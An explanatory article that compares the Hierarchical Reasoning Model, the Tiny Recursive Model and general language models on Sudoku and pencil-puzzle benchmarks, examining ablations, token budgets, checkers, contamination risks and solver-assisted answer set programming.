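Training a loop like this is normally expensive, because the program has to store every intermediate state to work out how each parameter affected the final error. HRM avoids this with a one-step gradient, which follows the error back through only the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as constant. The justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point $z^*$, where another update $\mathcal{F}$ leaves it unchanged. The exact effect of the parameters $\theta$ is then

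$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial \theta},$$

where $J$ measures how much of a small change in the state survives one update. The one-step gradient replaces $(I-J)^{-1}$ with $I$, the identity matrix, which is reasonable when $J$ is small. If the state were a single number and each update halved any disturbance, $J$ would be 0.5 and the exact answer would be twice the approximation. Training would adjust the parameter in the right direction but by the wrong amount. With hundreds of numbers, the direction can be wrong too.

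Training also compares HRM's grid with the correct solution after every segment, adjusts the parameters, and passes the current state to the next segment. Each segment learns to get closer to the answer from whatever state it receives. Palm and colleagues had measured the loss at every step for a similar reason. A small extra output learns to predict whether the grid is already correct, so training can move on to another puzzle early.

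### What 1,000 training puzzles means

An ordinary eight-layer transformer the same size as HRM, trained on the same 1,000 puzzles but limited to one pass, solved 0%. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the full set of 3.83 million puzzles, it solved 16.9%, which is less than the easy puzzles' likely share of the test. HRM solved 55% when trained on 1,000 puzzles and nearly all when trained on the full set, but the paper's abstract mentions the near-perfect performance right after the 1,000 training examples.

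The figure of 1,000 training puzzles leaves out the shuffled copies that the training program makes of each one by relabelling digits and moving parts of the grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports 1,000 copies per puzzle, so a network can train on about a million different-looking grids. By relabelling the digits, the designers build into the training data their knowledge that the rules treat digits as interchangeable, which the network would otherwise have to learn for itself.

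This technique is fair, and learning so much from 1,000 distinct puzzles is still impressive. SATNet trained on 9,000 puzzles and solved only 3.2% of Palm's sparser puzzles, although those are a different test.

Karasawa and Ichikawa checked the result by running Sapient's published network on all 422,790 test puzzles, and it solved 55.08%. They did not train a new network, so this confirms the released network's score but does not show how much the score might vary with a new training run.

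### What the Tiny Recursive Model removed

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, doubted both HRM's biological justification and its fixed-point argument. She found that HRM's states were still changing noticeably when the one-step gradient assumes they have settled. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps HRM's repeated updates but drops much of the rest.

TRM has one network with two layers. It stores a proposed answer $y$ and a second state $z$ that serves as scratch paper.

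1. The network updates $z$ six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the current $z$.
2. The same network then updates $y$ once, using $y$ and $z$ but not the puzzle. The missing puzzle is how the network can tell which of its two jobs it is doing.
3. It does all of this three times. Training follows the error back through every update in the third round.
4. As in HRM, training compares the answer with the solution and carries both states forward, for up to 16 rounds of supervision.

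With about five million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part at a time to see what mattered.

| Version | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| TRM with fewer repeated updates | 73.7% |
| TRM with attention between cells | 74.7% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer updates | 79.5% |
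| TRM without averaging parameters over training | 79.9% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's method of learning when to stop | 86.1% |

The one-step gradient causes by far the largest drop, taking TRM almost back to HRM's score. The drops in the table overlap, adding up to far more than the 32 points between TRM and HRM, so they don't give each part a fixed share of the improvement.

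The row about attention shows how closely this version of TRM is tailored to the Sudoku test. With attention, a transformer computes for each input how much each cell should draw on every other. This version replaces attention with fixed learned connections between the 81 positions, which helped on Sudoku but scored 0% on large mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3% of them. Because the connections are fixed, the Sudoku version would also have to be rebuilt and retrained to take a larger grid.

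A larger version of TRM did worse, probably because a larger network can memorize a training set of only 1,000 puzzles. More repetition also helped only up to a point. When Jolicoeur-Martineau nearly doubled the number of layers TRM passes through in each round, its solve rate fell to 84.2%. HRM improved with more updates than its designers had used, but its best score was 62.3%.

### Which parts of HRM matter

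Several groups found that HRM does about as well without the two-speed design that gives it its name. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module and doubled the layers in the low-level one. The simpler network did as well or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*, used a single repeated block. Their network first updates its state with the puzzle as input, then keeps refining the state without it. They report that, with up to eight times fewer parameters, it beats HRM by more than 10% on Sudoku and mazes.

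Repetition, however, seems essential. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with two transformers that repeatedly refine a single state and two networks that do not refine their answers. HRM and the two refining transformers steadily corrected their grids over 16 steps, while the other two networks stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. One of the refining transformers had a slightly higher solve rate than HRM. Repetition also explains why an eight-layer transformer with one pass at the puzzle scored 0% in Wang and colleagues' test, while a very similar one that apparently kept HRM's repeated segments matched HRM in Ge and colleagues' test.

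There is similar evidence from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), repeated supervision raised HRM's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed recursion raised it only from 35.7% to 39%.

It is less clear whether a network benefits from a separate scratch state. TRM lost 15.5 points without one, but Ge and colleagues removed one from HRM without hurting its performance. The two networks differ in size and in how far training backpropagates the error, so both results may be right for their own designs.

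Ge and colleagues also found that the stopping rule does not improve HRM's answers. HRM's own test program ignores the rule and always runs the maximum number of segments, which gave the best accuracy. But HRM often finished a grid in only two to four segments, whereas a person fills in dozens of cells one after another. Ge and colleagues compare this to a diffusion model that learns to jump from a noisy picture almost directly to a clean one.

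### Reasoning or guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a puzzle with one blank cell. On other very easy puzzles, it found the correct answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept its solution on such puzzles only about 75% of the time. HRM can also overwrite the givens, because nothing in its design forces it to copy them.

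HRM's failure on easy puzzles is understandable, because it had trained on very hard ones and had little practice at leaving an almost finished grid alone. When Ren and Liu added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and the solve rate on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9%. The original failure still undermines the fixed-point argument behind the one-step gradient, which assumes that HRM stops changing its state once it has the right answer.

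They also tracked the error on individual hard puzzles from segment to segment. It usually fell quickly at first, then stayed about the same for many segments, and then either dropped to zero almost at once or never reached it. While the error was flat, HRM's state often stayed near what they call a false fixed point, a stable state that gives a wrong grid.

To explain what makes a wrong grid stable, Ren and Liu count its repeated digits. If $\text{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times the digit $d$ appears in a row, column or box $u$, the score is

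$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\bigl(0,\ \text{count}(d,u) - 1\bigr).$$

Changing a single 5 to a 7 in a finished grid gives a score of 3, because the row, the column and the box each now have an extra 7. In the case Ren and Liu mapped, the score rose slightly between the false fixed point and the true one before falling to zero. The two 4×4 grids shown earlier, which differ in ten cells, show how such a rise can happen. Both score zero, but only one matches the fifth given. A network that had settled on the other would have to change all ten cells together to reach the correct grid, since changing just one would raise the score to 3. Ren and Liu caution that HRM may not be minimizing this score at all.

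If HRM gets stuck by chance, more attempts should help. Ren and Liu made nine relabelled copies of each test puzzle, ran HRM on them and took a majority vote among the runs that stopped with an answer. This raised the solve rate from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten saved versions of the network from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining both kinds of voting with the easier training copies gave 96.9%.

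The 96.9% score comes from many runs per puzzle, so it is not directly comparable with the 55% from a single run. Relabelling improved the score because renaming the digits often changed whether HRM solved a puzzle, even though it had trained on relabelled puzzles. A solver that had fully learned the rules would not be affected by the digits' names.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM resembles guessing more than reasoning. Wang and colleagues had looked at HRM's intermediate grids and thought the process resembled a search that backtracks at dead ends. Rodrigues and Kang, who interfered with the network directly, describe its high-level state as a solution that HRM gradually refines. Erasing that state after the first step lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, while erasing it at the last step lowered accuracy by 26.0 points. Moving a later state to an earlier step helped slightly.

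If each of 16 puzzles is solved in a sudden jump at a different segment, their average error still falls smoothly. Ren and Liu saw this kind of smooth average in their own results, so the averages in the other study do not rule out jumps.

Calling HRM's attempts "guessing" is somewhat misleading. A random guess at 56 blanks has no realistic chance of being right, so each attempt must use a great deal of learned structure. The benefit from repeated attempts is also weak evidence against reasoning, since a careful person who sometimes makes slips would also do better with repeated attempts. The experiments do show that HRM, unlike a simple backtracking program, has no reliable way to recognise a dead end and try something else.

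Later networks score close to 100% on the benchmark, often by running several attempts in parallel. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists 97% for a group of networks that uses the answer from whichever network stops first, and 98.75% for a version of TRM that adds noise and picks the most promising attempt. The highest score it lists is 99.90%, from a diffusion network that keeps a hidden state between steps.

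### The argument that language models must fail

The strongest version of the argument against language models concerns the amount of computation behind each token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of work before it writes a token. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical results that place such a network, when it answers in one pass, in a class of shallow circuits thought to be too weak for many problems that ordinary programs solve easily. A hard Sudoku needs a long chain of dependent steps, so a language model has to write them out and read them back, and one wrong step can invalidate those that follow. HRM can apply hundreds of layers of computation to the whole grid and revise any cell without writing out intermediate steps.

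Pathway (2026), a company developing a rival to the transformer, makes the same argument more sharply. It says that a transformer has a working space of only about a thousand numbers per token, cannot hold several strategies at once, and cannot reconsider a move without writing out every step of its reasoning. The company's chief executive repeats the argument in TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* and treats the 0% scores as evidence of a structural limit.

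There is good experimental evidence for one part of this argument, that depth of computation matters. Wang and colleagues found that adding layers to a one-pass transformer improved its results on Sudoku-Extreme and adding width did not, though even very deep transformers remained far behind HRM. All of these networks trained on the same puzzles, so the comparison isolates the effect of their design.

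But those transformers had to give the answer immediately. When a model can write out its reasoning, the limit on one pass no longer applies, because each new token adds another pass. Wang and colleagues accept this when they restrict their claim to models working "purely end-to-end". They object that written reasoning is slow and fragile, but speed and error rates may change from one model to the next, so a test of three models cannot establish a limit on what written reasoning can do.

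A model can also write out its reasoning without committing to a digit. It can note that a cell is 3 or 4, try one digit and return to the other, as a person does with pencil marks. Shah and colleagues' test of candidates suggested that a transformer can keep track of alternatives to some extent even without written notes.

Both of HRM's modules are transformers, so describing the contest as transformers against something newer is also misleading. Unlike an ordinary language model, HRM reuses its layers many times before it answers.

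Pathway says its system, BDH (Dragon Hatchling), solved 97.4% of "approximately 250,000 difficult puzzles" without written reasoning. It cites internal data and no outside evaluation. The test has far fewer puzzles than the 423,000 in Sudoku-Extreme, and Pathway does not explain how the two sets are related. The claim is plausible, since other small networks score as high or higher. But without the puzzles, the training data and the trained network, nobody outside the company can confirm it the way Karasawa and Ichikawa confirmed HRM's 55%.

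Pathway also describes BDH as an architecture that can handle both language and Sudoku, which does not mean that one trained model did both. Results from a network trained only on Sudoku would be weak evidence about whether the design can replace a general language model.

### Where the zeros come from

Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, all released in early 2025, through the companies' APIs, and each model scored zero. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Ren and Liu, Karasawa and Ichikawa, and Pathway all copied these scores from Wang and colleagues' paper, so the repeated zeros come from a single experiment.

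Wang and colleagues state only one output budget, an 8K context for Claude. That leaves about 150 tokens per blank in a puzzle with 56 blanks. If following and rejecting a wrong guess took 300 tokens, rejecting 22 of them would use about 6,600. This estimate is rough, and a model that missed some of tdoku's deductions would have to guess more often. A zero under this limit could mean that Claude could not solve the puzzles or that it ran out of tokens.

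The zeros also may not mean that the language models never solve the tasks. Wang and colleagues write that the language models failed completely, but elsewhere they write that the baseline methods "almost never" solved the tasks. Sample size matters too, since zero correct answers out of 100, for example, would be consistent with a true solve rate of up to about 3%.

Differences in training make the comparison more uneven. HRM was trained on shuffled versions of 1,000 puzzles from the same collection as the test, and it only fills 9×9 grids. The language models had no special training for the test, but they had the advantage of being able to follow rules stated in words, which HRM has to infer from solved grids. The same-size transformer that also scored 0% is a much fairer comparison for HRM because it had the same training.

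A fairer test of the architectural argument would train a language model on Sudoku and let it write out its search. Shah and colleagues partly did this by training a network that solved most ordinary puzzles while writing one token at a time. But those puzzles never required a guess, so the result does not show that such a network could solve Sudoku-Extreme.

The three zeros therefore support only the narrow claim that these models, as tested in 2025, could not do what a small specialised network could. They are not evidence of how later language models perform, especially with larger output budgets.

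### HRM on handmade puzzles

Karasawa and Ichikawa, of the Japanese company Insight Edge, compared HRM with somewhat newer language models on nikoli_100, a set of handmade standard Sudokus from Nikoli. They presented the study, which was not peer-reviewed, at a Japanese conference in March 2026.

The researchers used Sapient's published version of HRM, trained on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, without further training. They gave the language models the Sudoku-Bench prompts in single-shot and multi-step modes. In multi-step mode, the models placed one digit per turn, and the researchers wrote the beginning of each response to encourage the model to analyse the grid first. The language models could not use code.

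| System | Single-shot solve rate | Multi-step solve rate | Correct digits before the first error or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 98% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% | 2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 4% | 4.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0.60 |

The researchers limited output to 8,192 tokens, and Gemini ran out of tokens on most of the single-shot puzzles. When they removed the explicit limit and reran that test, Gemini's score rose only from 0% to 2%. They did not repeat the other tests without the limit.

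The Claude single-shot scores are harder to interpret because the prompt did not ask for reasoning, and Karasawa and Ichikawa mention switching on a thinking mode only for Gemini. If the Claude models gave the 81 digits without writing out any reasoning first, their scores of zero are little evidence of how well they reason in writing.

The average number of correct digits also obscures large differences between puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed about 487 correct digits over 100 puzzles, and roughly 223 of them came from the four puzzles it solved. It averaged fewer than three correct digits on the other 96. It usually failed almost immediately, but when it got past the start, it could sometimes finish the grid.

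HRM is unlikely to have scored 98% by memorizing puzzles. Karasawa and Ichikawa compared nikoli_100 with about 3.83 million Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and found no exact match. Their check would have missed a relabelled copy, but Nikoli made the nikoli_100 puzzles specially for the benchmark, and this version of HRM had trained on only 1,000 puzzles.

HRM therefore did much better on puzzles designed for human insight than on Sudoku-Extreme, although the two sets have almost the same average number of blanks, 55.72 and 55.79. It also needed fewer segments, averaging 3.3 on the 98 handmade puzzles it solved and 5.6 on the 48 it solved in a sample of 100 from Sudoku-Extreme. By the fifth segment, it had solved 91% of the handmade set. The averages leave out unsolved puzzles, including 52 in the Sudoku-Extreme sample, so the real difference is probably larger. On the two handmade puzzles it failed,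 the number of correct cells fluctuated between 46 and 63 through all 16 segments.

Karasawa and Ichikawa explain this by the size of the search. A Nikoli puzzle may require a person to find a clever deduction, but it leaves a solver program few possibilities to explore. This is consistent with the backtracking counts: tdoku averages 0.45 backtracks on the Sudoku-Bench puzzles it was measured on, so it solves at least 55% of them without undoing a guess. Pelánek's solving times suggest that a person also spends much of the time looking for the next place where progress is possible. HRM updates every cell at once, so it may avoid most of that work.

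The same result casts doubt on the claim that language models score zero because they cannot search. If long searches were the main obstacle, the models should have done much better on puzzles that need so little guessing, but they solved between 0% and 4%. Most attempts in the multi-step test went wrong within the first few digits, and an inability to backtrack can hardly explain a wrong digit on the second or third turn of a puzzle that a program can often solve without guessing. Fragile written reasoning could still explain these failures, and so could the token limit in some of the tests.

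## How general language models' scores rose, late 2025 to 2026

The low scores described so far come from models released in the first nine months of 2025, several of which had small output budgets. Newer models with more room to reason do much better. OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly solved a third of the puzzles in Sudoku-Bench in 2025. By March 2026, its successor GPT-5.2 had solved more than half of a mixed set of logic puzzles, with a program checking its moves.

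### GPT-5 on Sudoku-Bench

The 33% figure comes from newsletters. Projects of AI's *GPT-5 becomes first AI to solve full 9x9 puzzles* reported it in late 2025. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) adds that GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had the top scores, with 80.0% on 4×4 puzzles and 25.7% on 9×9 puzzles. Those percentages match 12 of Sudoku-Bench's 15 smallest puzzles and 18 of its 70 largest. All three figures are second-hand, because Sakana AI's announcement, last updated in May 2025, doesn't include a GPT-5 score.

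If these figures are right, nearly all of the improvement came from large grids. Compared with o3-mini-high, the best model of May 2025, GPT-5 solved one more puzzle at 4×4 and 16 more at 9×9. The 9×9 scores are not fully comparable, because the digest describes GPT-5's as a multi-step result, while o3-mini-high solved its two puzzles in single-shot mode.

The newsletters Projects of AI and Generative AI Art wrongly called GPT-5 the first AI to solve a full 9×9 Sudoku. Seely and colleagues had already reported two solutions by o3-mini-high, and small neural networks had been solving 9×9 grids for years. The claim could be true of 9×9 variants if both of o3-mini-high's puzzles were standard Sudokus, but neither newsletter limits it to variants. Projects of AI also wrote that 33% was nearly double the previous record. The best score in May was 14%, so either another model had reached about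 17% in between or the newsletter had the wrong record.

The mix of puzzles matters more, because 20 of the 70 large grids are standard Sudokus from Nikoli, and a model that solved 18 of those and none of the variants would also score 25.7%. GPT-5's score is good evidence that it could complete a long 9×9 solution, but much weaker evidence that it could find break-ins under unfamiliar rules.

GPT-5 still held first place in March 2026, and there appears to be no public Sudoku-Bench score for any model released in 2026.

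### How Pencil Puzzle Bench works

The best evidence on newer models comes from a broader test, *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026). Waugh gave 300 logic puzzles to 51 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. There are 15 puzzles of each of 20 types, and Sudoku is only one of them. In most of the other types, the solver shades cells, draws a loop or divides the grid into regions.

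Waugh took the puzzles from puzz.link, a Japanese site where hobbyists share puzzles they have made. His full collection has 62,231 puzzles of 94 types, and he used a solver program to confirm that each has exactly one solution. For the test he chose the 20 most common types. Within each type he took the five puzzles that need the fewest moves, five from the middle and the five that need the most.

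The site's rules engine can check the grid after any move and report which rule is broken and where, with messages such as "Duplicate number in row" in Sudoku. It does not compare the grid with the solution, so it can miss a wrong digit at first. In the 4×4 puzzle with five givens, a 4 in the top-left cell is wrong but breaks no rule. The engine would report an error only later, for example when the model also put a 4 in r1c4, where it belongs.

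Waugh ran the models in two modes. In direct mode, which corresponds to single-shot, the model receives the rules, a solved example and the puzzle as text, and returns all its moves in one response. The moves are mouse clicks at coordinates, so a model that solves the puzzle but miscounts a column still fails. In agentic mode, the model makes moves over many turns and sees the new grid after each one. It can start over or ask the engine to check the grid. If it stops early, the program prompts it to continue, up to 5,000 moves.

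The agentic setup is much more forgiving than Sudoku-Bench's multi-step mode, where the first wrong digit ends the run. The median agentic attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes. The longest took 1,221 turns, and some lasted many hours.

### Scores at release and afterwards

Most models attempted only 30 puzzles in agentic mode, all from four types. The top three models attempted 84, according to *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the release post from Waugh's company, Approximate Labs. Waugh's error rates imply that 36 of the 84 came from the same four types and three from each of the other 16, so only three were Sudokus.

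| Model | Direct mode, 300 puzzles | Agentic mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 81 (27.0%) | 47 of 84 (56.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 82 (27.3%) | 28 of 84 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 (20.0%) | 28 of 84 (33.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 1 (0.3%) | 9 of 30 (30.0%) |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 18 (6.0%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| o3 | 9 (3.0%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
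| GPT-4.1 | 0 (0%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |

The two columns use different puzzles, so the difference between a model's 27% and 56% does not measure how much agentic mode improved its score. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per mode. Together, the models solved about half of the 300 puzzles, far more than any single model solved in direct mode.

Waugh also looked for what makes a puzzle hard. The number of moves in a solution explained only 9% of the variation in solve rates, while how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained 39%. He interprets this to mean that a model can continue a repetitive solution from the part it has already found, while an irregular one requires a new decision at every step. However, puzzle type alone explained 24%, and different types use different moves, so some of the compression effect may be due to type.

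Scores have since risen a long way. A third-party copy of the benchmark's later leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 97.6%, GPT-5.5 at 83.3% and GPT-5.4 at 70.2%. These percentages match 82, 70 and 59 puzzles solved out of 84, and two of the three can't result from a 300-puzzle set, so they are probably comparable with GPT-5.2's 56.0% rather than its 27.0%. It is unclear whether the list includes only agentic runs or counts a puzzle as solved if the model solved it in either mode. The exact figures need confirmation because neither Waugh's paper nor the release post covers these models.

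### Four possible explanations

Several changes could have produced the higher scores, and they lead to different predictions.

- If models have become better at deduction, a newer model should solve more puzzles than an older one with the same amount of reasoning, and it should make its first mistake later.
- If they search for longer, a single model should improve when it gets more tokens and fail when something cuts it off.
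- If the checker is responsible, a model should do better with it than without it on the same puzzles, and scores without a checker should not rise.
- If developers have trained models on similar puzzles, the gains should shrink on newly made puzzles and on types that nobody trains on.

These can all be true at once. The available results say most about the amount of reasoning and least about training.

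### Reasoning effort, time limits and cost

OpenAI lets users choose how much GPT-5.2 reasons before it answers. Waugh ran the model at all five settings in direct mode. The last column shows the recorded cost of the attempts divided by the number of puzzles solved.

| Reasoning effort | Solved, of 300 | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | not listed | not listed |
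| Low | 7 | $0.07 | about $3 |
| Medium | 28 | $0.47 | about $5 |
| High | 62 | $1.07 | about $5 |
| Extra high | 81 | $3.76 | about $14 |

This is the clearest result in the benchmark. Every row uses the same model, puzzles and prompt, and none uses a checker, so the difference must come from the extra reasoning. Waugh calls this an 81-fold improvement, but GPT-5.2 solved only one puzzle without reasoning. If it had solved two, the improvement would have been about 40-fold.

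A model can use extra reasoning tokens to guess and backtrack, to follow a longer chain of deductions, or to check its work, and the scores don't show how it used them.

At the highest setting, many requests also failed before GPT-5.2 returned an answer. Waugh's full results list 132 such failures out of 300 requests, or 44%, although his text gives 35%. The requests failed after one to four hours, mostly between two and three, and he suspects a time limit on OpenAI's servers. If all of those requests had succeeded, GPT-5.2 would have solved 71% of the puzzles.

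The true figure is probably much closer to 27%. In agentic mode, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 9 of 30 puzzles, and 20 of its runs ended in errors. Another version, labelled "1m", apparently because it can hold a million tokens, had no errors and solved 11, so most of the runs that broke off would apparently have failed anyway. Counting only completed runs would therefore be misleading, because it would give the first version a score of 90%.

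A higher effort setting did not help every model. Gemini 3 Pro solved 12 puzzles at its minimal setting and 10 at its high one. Attempts cost $0.27 and $0.33 respectively, so the setting seems to have made little difference to how much the model reasoned.

In agentic mode, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort cost $9.74 per attempt, or about $17 per solved puzzle. These figures understate the actual cost because the records leave out tokens from runs that ended in an error. GPT-4o cost more, at $55.57 per agentic attempt, and solved nothing. The "1m" version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $169.27 per attempt and about $725 per solved puzzle. In direct mode, Grok 4.1 Fast solved 17 puzzles for about a cent each.

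### More puzzles solved for similar money

Longer reasoning cannot easily explain the whole rise. The next table compares older and newer models from the same product lines in direct mode, with the average cost of an attempt as a rough measure of how much each model reasoned.

| Product line | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, 3 to 3.1 | 13 solved at $0.26 | 60 solved at $0.41 |
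| Claude Sonnet with thinking, 4.5 to 4.6 | 7 solved at $0.40 | 31 solved at $0.56 |
| Claude Opus with thinking, 4.5 to 4.6 | 18 solved at $0.78 | 82 solved at $3.18 |
| GPT at medium effort, 5 to 5.2 | 18 solved at $0.18 | 28 solved at $0.47 |

In the last two rows, cost rose about as fast as the number of puzzles solved, or faster, so those gains could come entirely from longer reasoning. In the top two rows, by contrast, Gemini solved more than four times as many puzzles for about 1.6 times the cost, and Sonnet did so for 1.4 times the cost. At each step up in GPT-5.2's effort level, cost grew at least as fast as the number of puzzles solved.

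So unless the price per token fell sharply between versions, the newer Gemini and Sonnet models solved more puzzles with the same number of tokens. They may deduce better, search more efficiently, or have been trained on more puzzles of this kind.

Knowing where a model makes its first mistake would help distinguish between these possibilities. In Karasawa and Ichikawa's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed more correct digits than Sonnet 4 under the same token limit, so a larger budget cannot explain the increase. But much of the increase came from the few puzzles that Sonnet 4.5 finished, and on the rest it made its first mistake nearly as early as Sonnet 4 did. No comparable counts exist for the stronger models of 2026.

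### What the checker adds

The best way to judge the checker's effect is to compare each model's results on the same puzzles in both modes. GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort solved 17 of its 84 agentic puzzles in direct mode and 47 in agentic mode. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 24 puzzles in direct mode and 28 in agentic mode. Without extended thinking, it solved none of 30 in direct mode and nine in agentic mode.

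GPT-5.2's gain of 30 puzzles is far too large to be luck, even from a single run. How much of it came from the checker is unclear, because agentic mode also shows the model the current grid, lets it erase mistakes and gives it many more turns to reason. Waugh did not run a version with the same turns but no checker, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the feedback.

The problem is most obvious for Claude without extended thinking. An attempt in direct mode cost five cents, which means the model wrote very little before committing to a full list of moves. An agentic attempt cost $10.89 and gave the model far more room to reason, so it might have solved several of those nine puzzles even without error messages.

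Agentic mode disproportionately helped some Claude models with weak direct scores. Waugh concludes that this holds for weak models generally, but of the 48 models he ran in agentic mode, 21 solved nothing, and most of these had also solved almost nothing in direct mode. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was one of the 21, failing all 30 puzzles with the same tools as the other models. The checker can show that a row contains the same digit twice, but the model still has to work out which one to change and what else depended on it.

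Agentic mode can also become a trial-and-error search. In an example run from Approximate Labs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 214 tool calls and erased the whole grid 62 times before it solved the puzzle. This resembles Long's 2023 tree search, except that here the model itself controls when to backtrack.

Models in direct mode had no checker, so feedback cannot explain why the best score there rose from nine puzzles for o3 to 82 for Claude Opus 4.6. Feedback also cannot explain much of GPT-5's 33% on Sudoku-Bench, which does not let a model try again after a mistake.

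### Published answers and practice puzzles

Training could raise a score in two ways. A model may have seen the answer to a test puzzle, which would make its score on that puzzle worthless. It may also have practised on many other puzzles of the same type. This is ordinary learning, but it changes what the score means, particularly for a benchmark that is supposed to present unfamiliar problems.

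Waugh argues that models are unlikely to have memorized the answers in his test. People on puzz.link share puzzles for others to solve and consider it bad manners to post solutions, so even a model trained on the whole site would have seen few answers. This argument is reasonable for text copied from the web, but it doesn't rule out a developer collecting the puzzles and computing the answers, which anyone can do with the solver program Waugh used.

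Since March 2026, Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), the benchmark's software package, has offered a download of all 62,231 puzzles with move-by-move solutions. It also includes two reinforcement learning environments, one of them for GRPO, the training method described earlier. The package's examples load the 300 test puzzles into these environments, so a researcher who copied the examples unchanged would be training a model on the test puzzles.

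The models in Waugh's paper came out before this release, so they could not have learned from it, but later models could have, including those that scored 70% to 98%. There is no evidence that any developer trained a model on it, but expecting developers to behave well is no longer enough to rule that out.

Sudoku-Bench has had a similar problem from the beginning, because Sakana AI released its record of human solves in March 2025 as training material. GPT-5 came out five months later, and the published scores cannot show whether OpenAI used any of this material.

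Practice on similar puzzles is more likely and harder to detect. Open collections of training tasks, such as Reasoning Gym, can generate as many standard Sudokus as a developer wants and mark the answers automatically. Cerebras, for example, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on its own Sudoku dataset to raise the model's accuracy on 9×9 puzzles. A large developer could do the same with many types of puzzle at once.

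One result, however, is weak evidence that practice was not the main reason for the rise. Waugh notes that Sudoku is among the most common puzzles in training data, yet the best model solved only five of his 15 Sudokus, while it solved every puzzle of a much less famous type. The evidence is weak because the types differ so much in difficulty.

A better test would compare a model's scores on the 300 published puzzles with its scores on 300 new ones of the same types and lengths. A model that remembered answers would do worse on the new set, but one that had only practised the types would do equally well on both. To detect that practice, a tester would also need puzzles of types that no training collection includes. Waugh's results include neither comparison.

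### Letting the model write a program

All of these scores come from models that had to find the solution themselves, even when a checker helped them. The results change completely when a model can hand the search to a solver, as *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) demonstrates. ASP here stands for answer set programming, a way of writing down what counts as a solution and leaving a solver to find one. These two lines state part of standard Sudoku:

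```
1 { cell(R,C,D) : D=1..9 } 1 :- R=1..9, C=1..9.
:- cell(R,C1,D), cell(R,C2,D), C1 < C2.
```

The first line gives every cell exactly one digit. The second forbids any grid in which a digit appears twice in the same row. A variant rule needs only another line or two. For the yellow circle in "Ascension", whose digit is the sum of r5c1 and r6c2, the line would be:

```
:- cell(7,3,S), cell(5,1,A), cell(6,2,B), S != A+B.
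```

Wizwand's *Constraint Satisfaction on SudokuBench*, a results page dated April 2026, lists what appear to be the paper's scores for five models.

| Model | On its own | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| o4-mini | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.0% | 21.7% |

The test is probably Sakana AI's. All the percentages are consistent with 100 puzzles run three times each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10.3% is close to the 11% that Seely and colleagues reported for a preview version. If the test is Sakana's, a model from early 2025 with a solver scored more than twice as high as GPT-5 without one.

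The comparison is also relevant to output budget. On a set of 12×12 logic puzzles from the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 25,000 tokens per puzzle with or without the solver, but it solved all of them with the solver and none without it. As the puzzles became harder, the unaided models eventually wrote less, while the models with a solver kept writing longer programs.

These scores measure how well a model can turn rules into exact statements. The model doesn't have to find the break-in or follow a chain of deductions, which is why Seely and colleagues kept tools out of their test. Translating the rules still takes skill. DeepSeek V3 failed more than three quarters of the puzzles even with the solver, and o4-mini, the best of the five models without the solver, came third when all five could use it. Even the best combination failed about a quarter of the puzzles, which suggests that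 some variants are hard to state precisely, as Seely and colleagues expected of puzzles like "Rat Run 7".

A model can also use a solver's output to find mistakes in its program without knowing the puzzle's answer. If the solver finds no solution, the program probably contains an extra or misstated rule, and if it finds several, a rule is probably missing. *ASP-Bench* (2026) tested this kind of correction on a wider range of problems. Its system wrote a program for each problem and revised it based on the solver's response until it worked, solving all 128 problems in the set.

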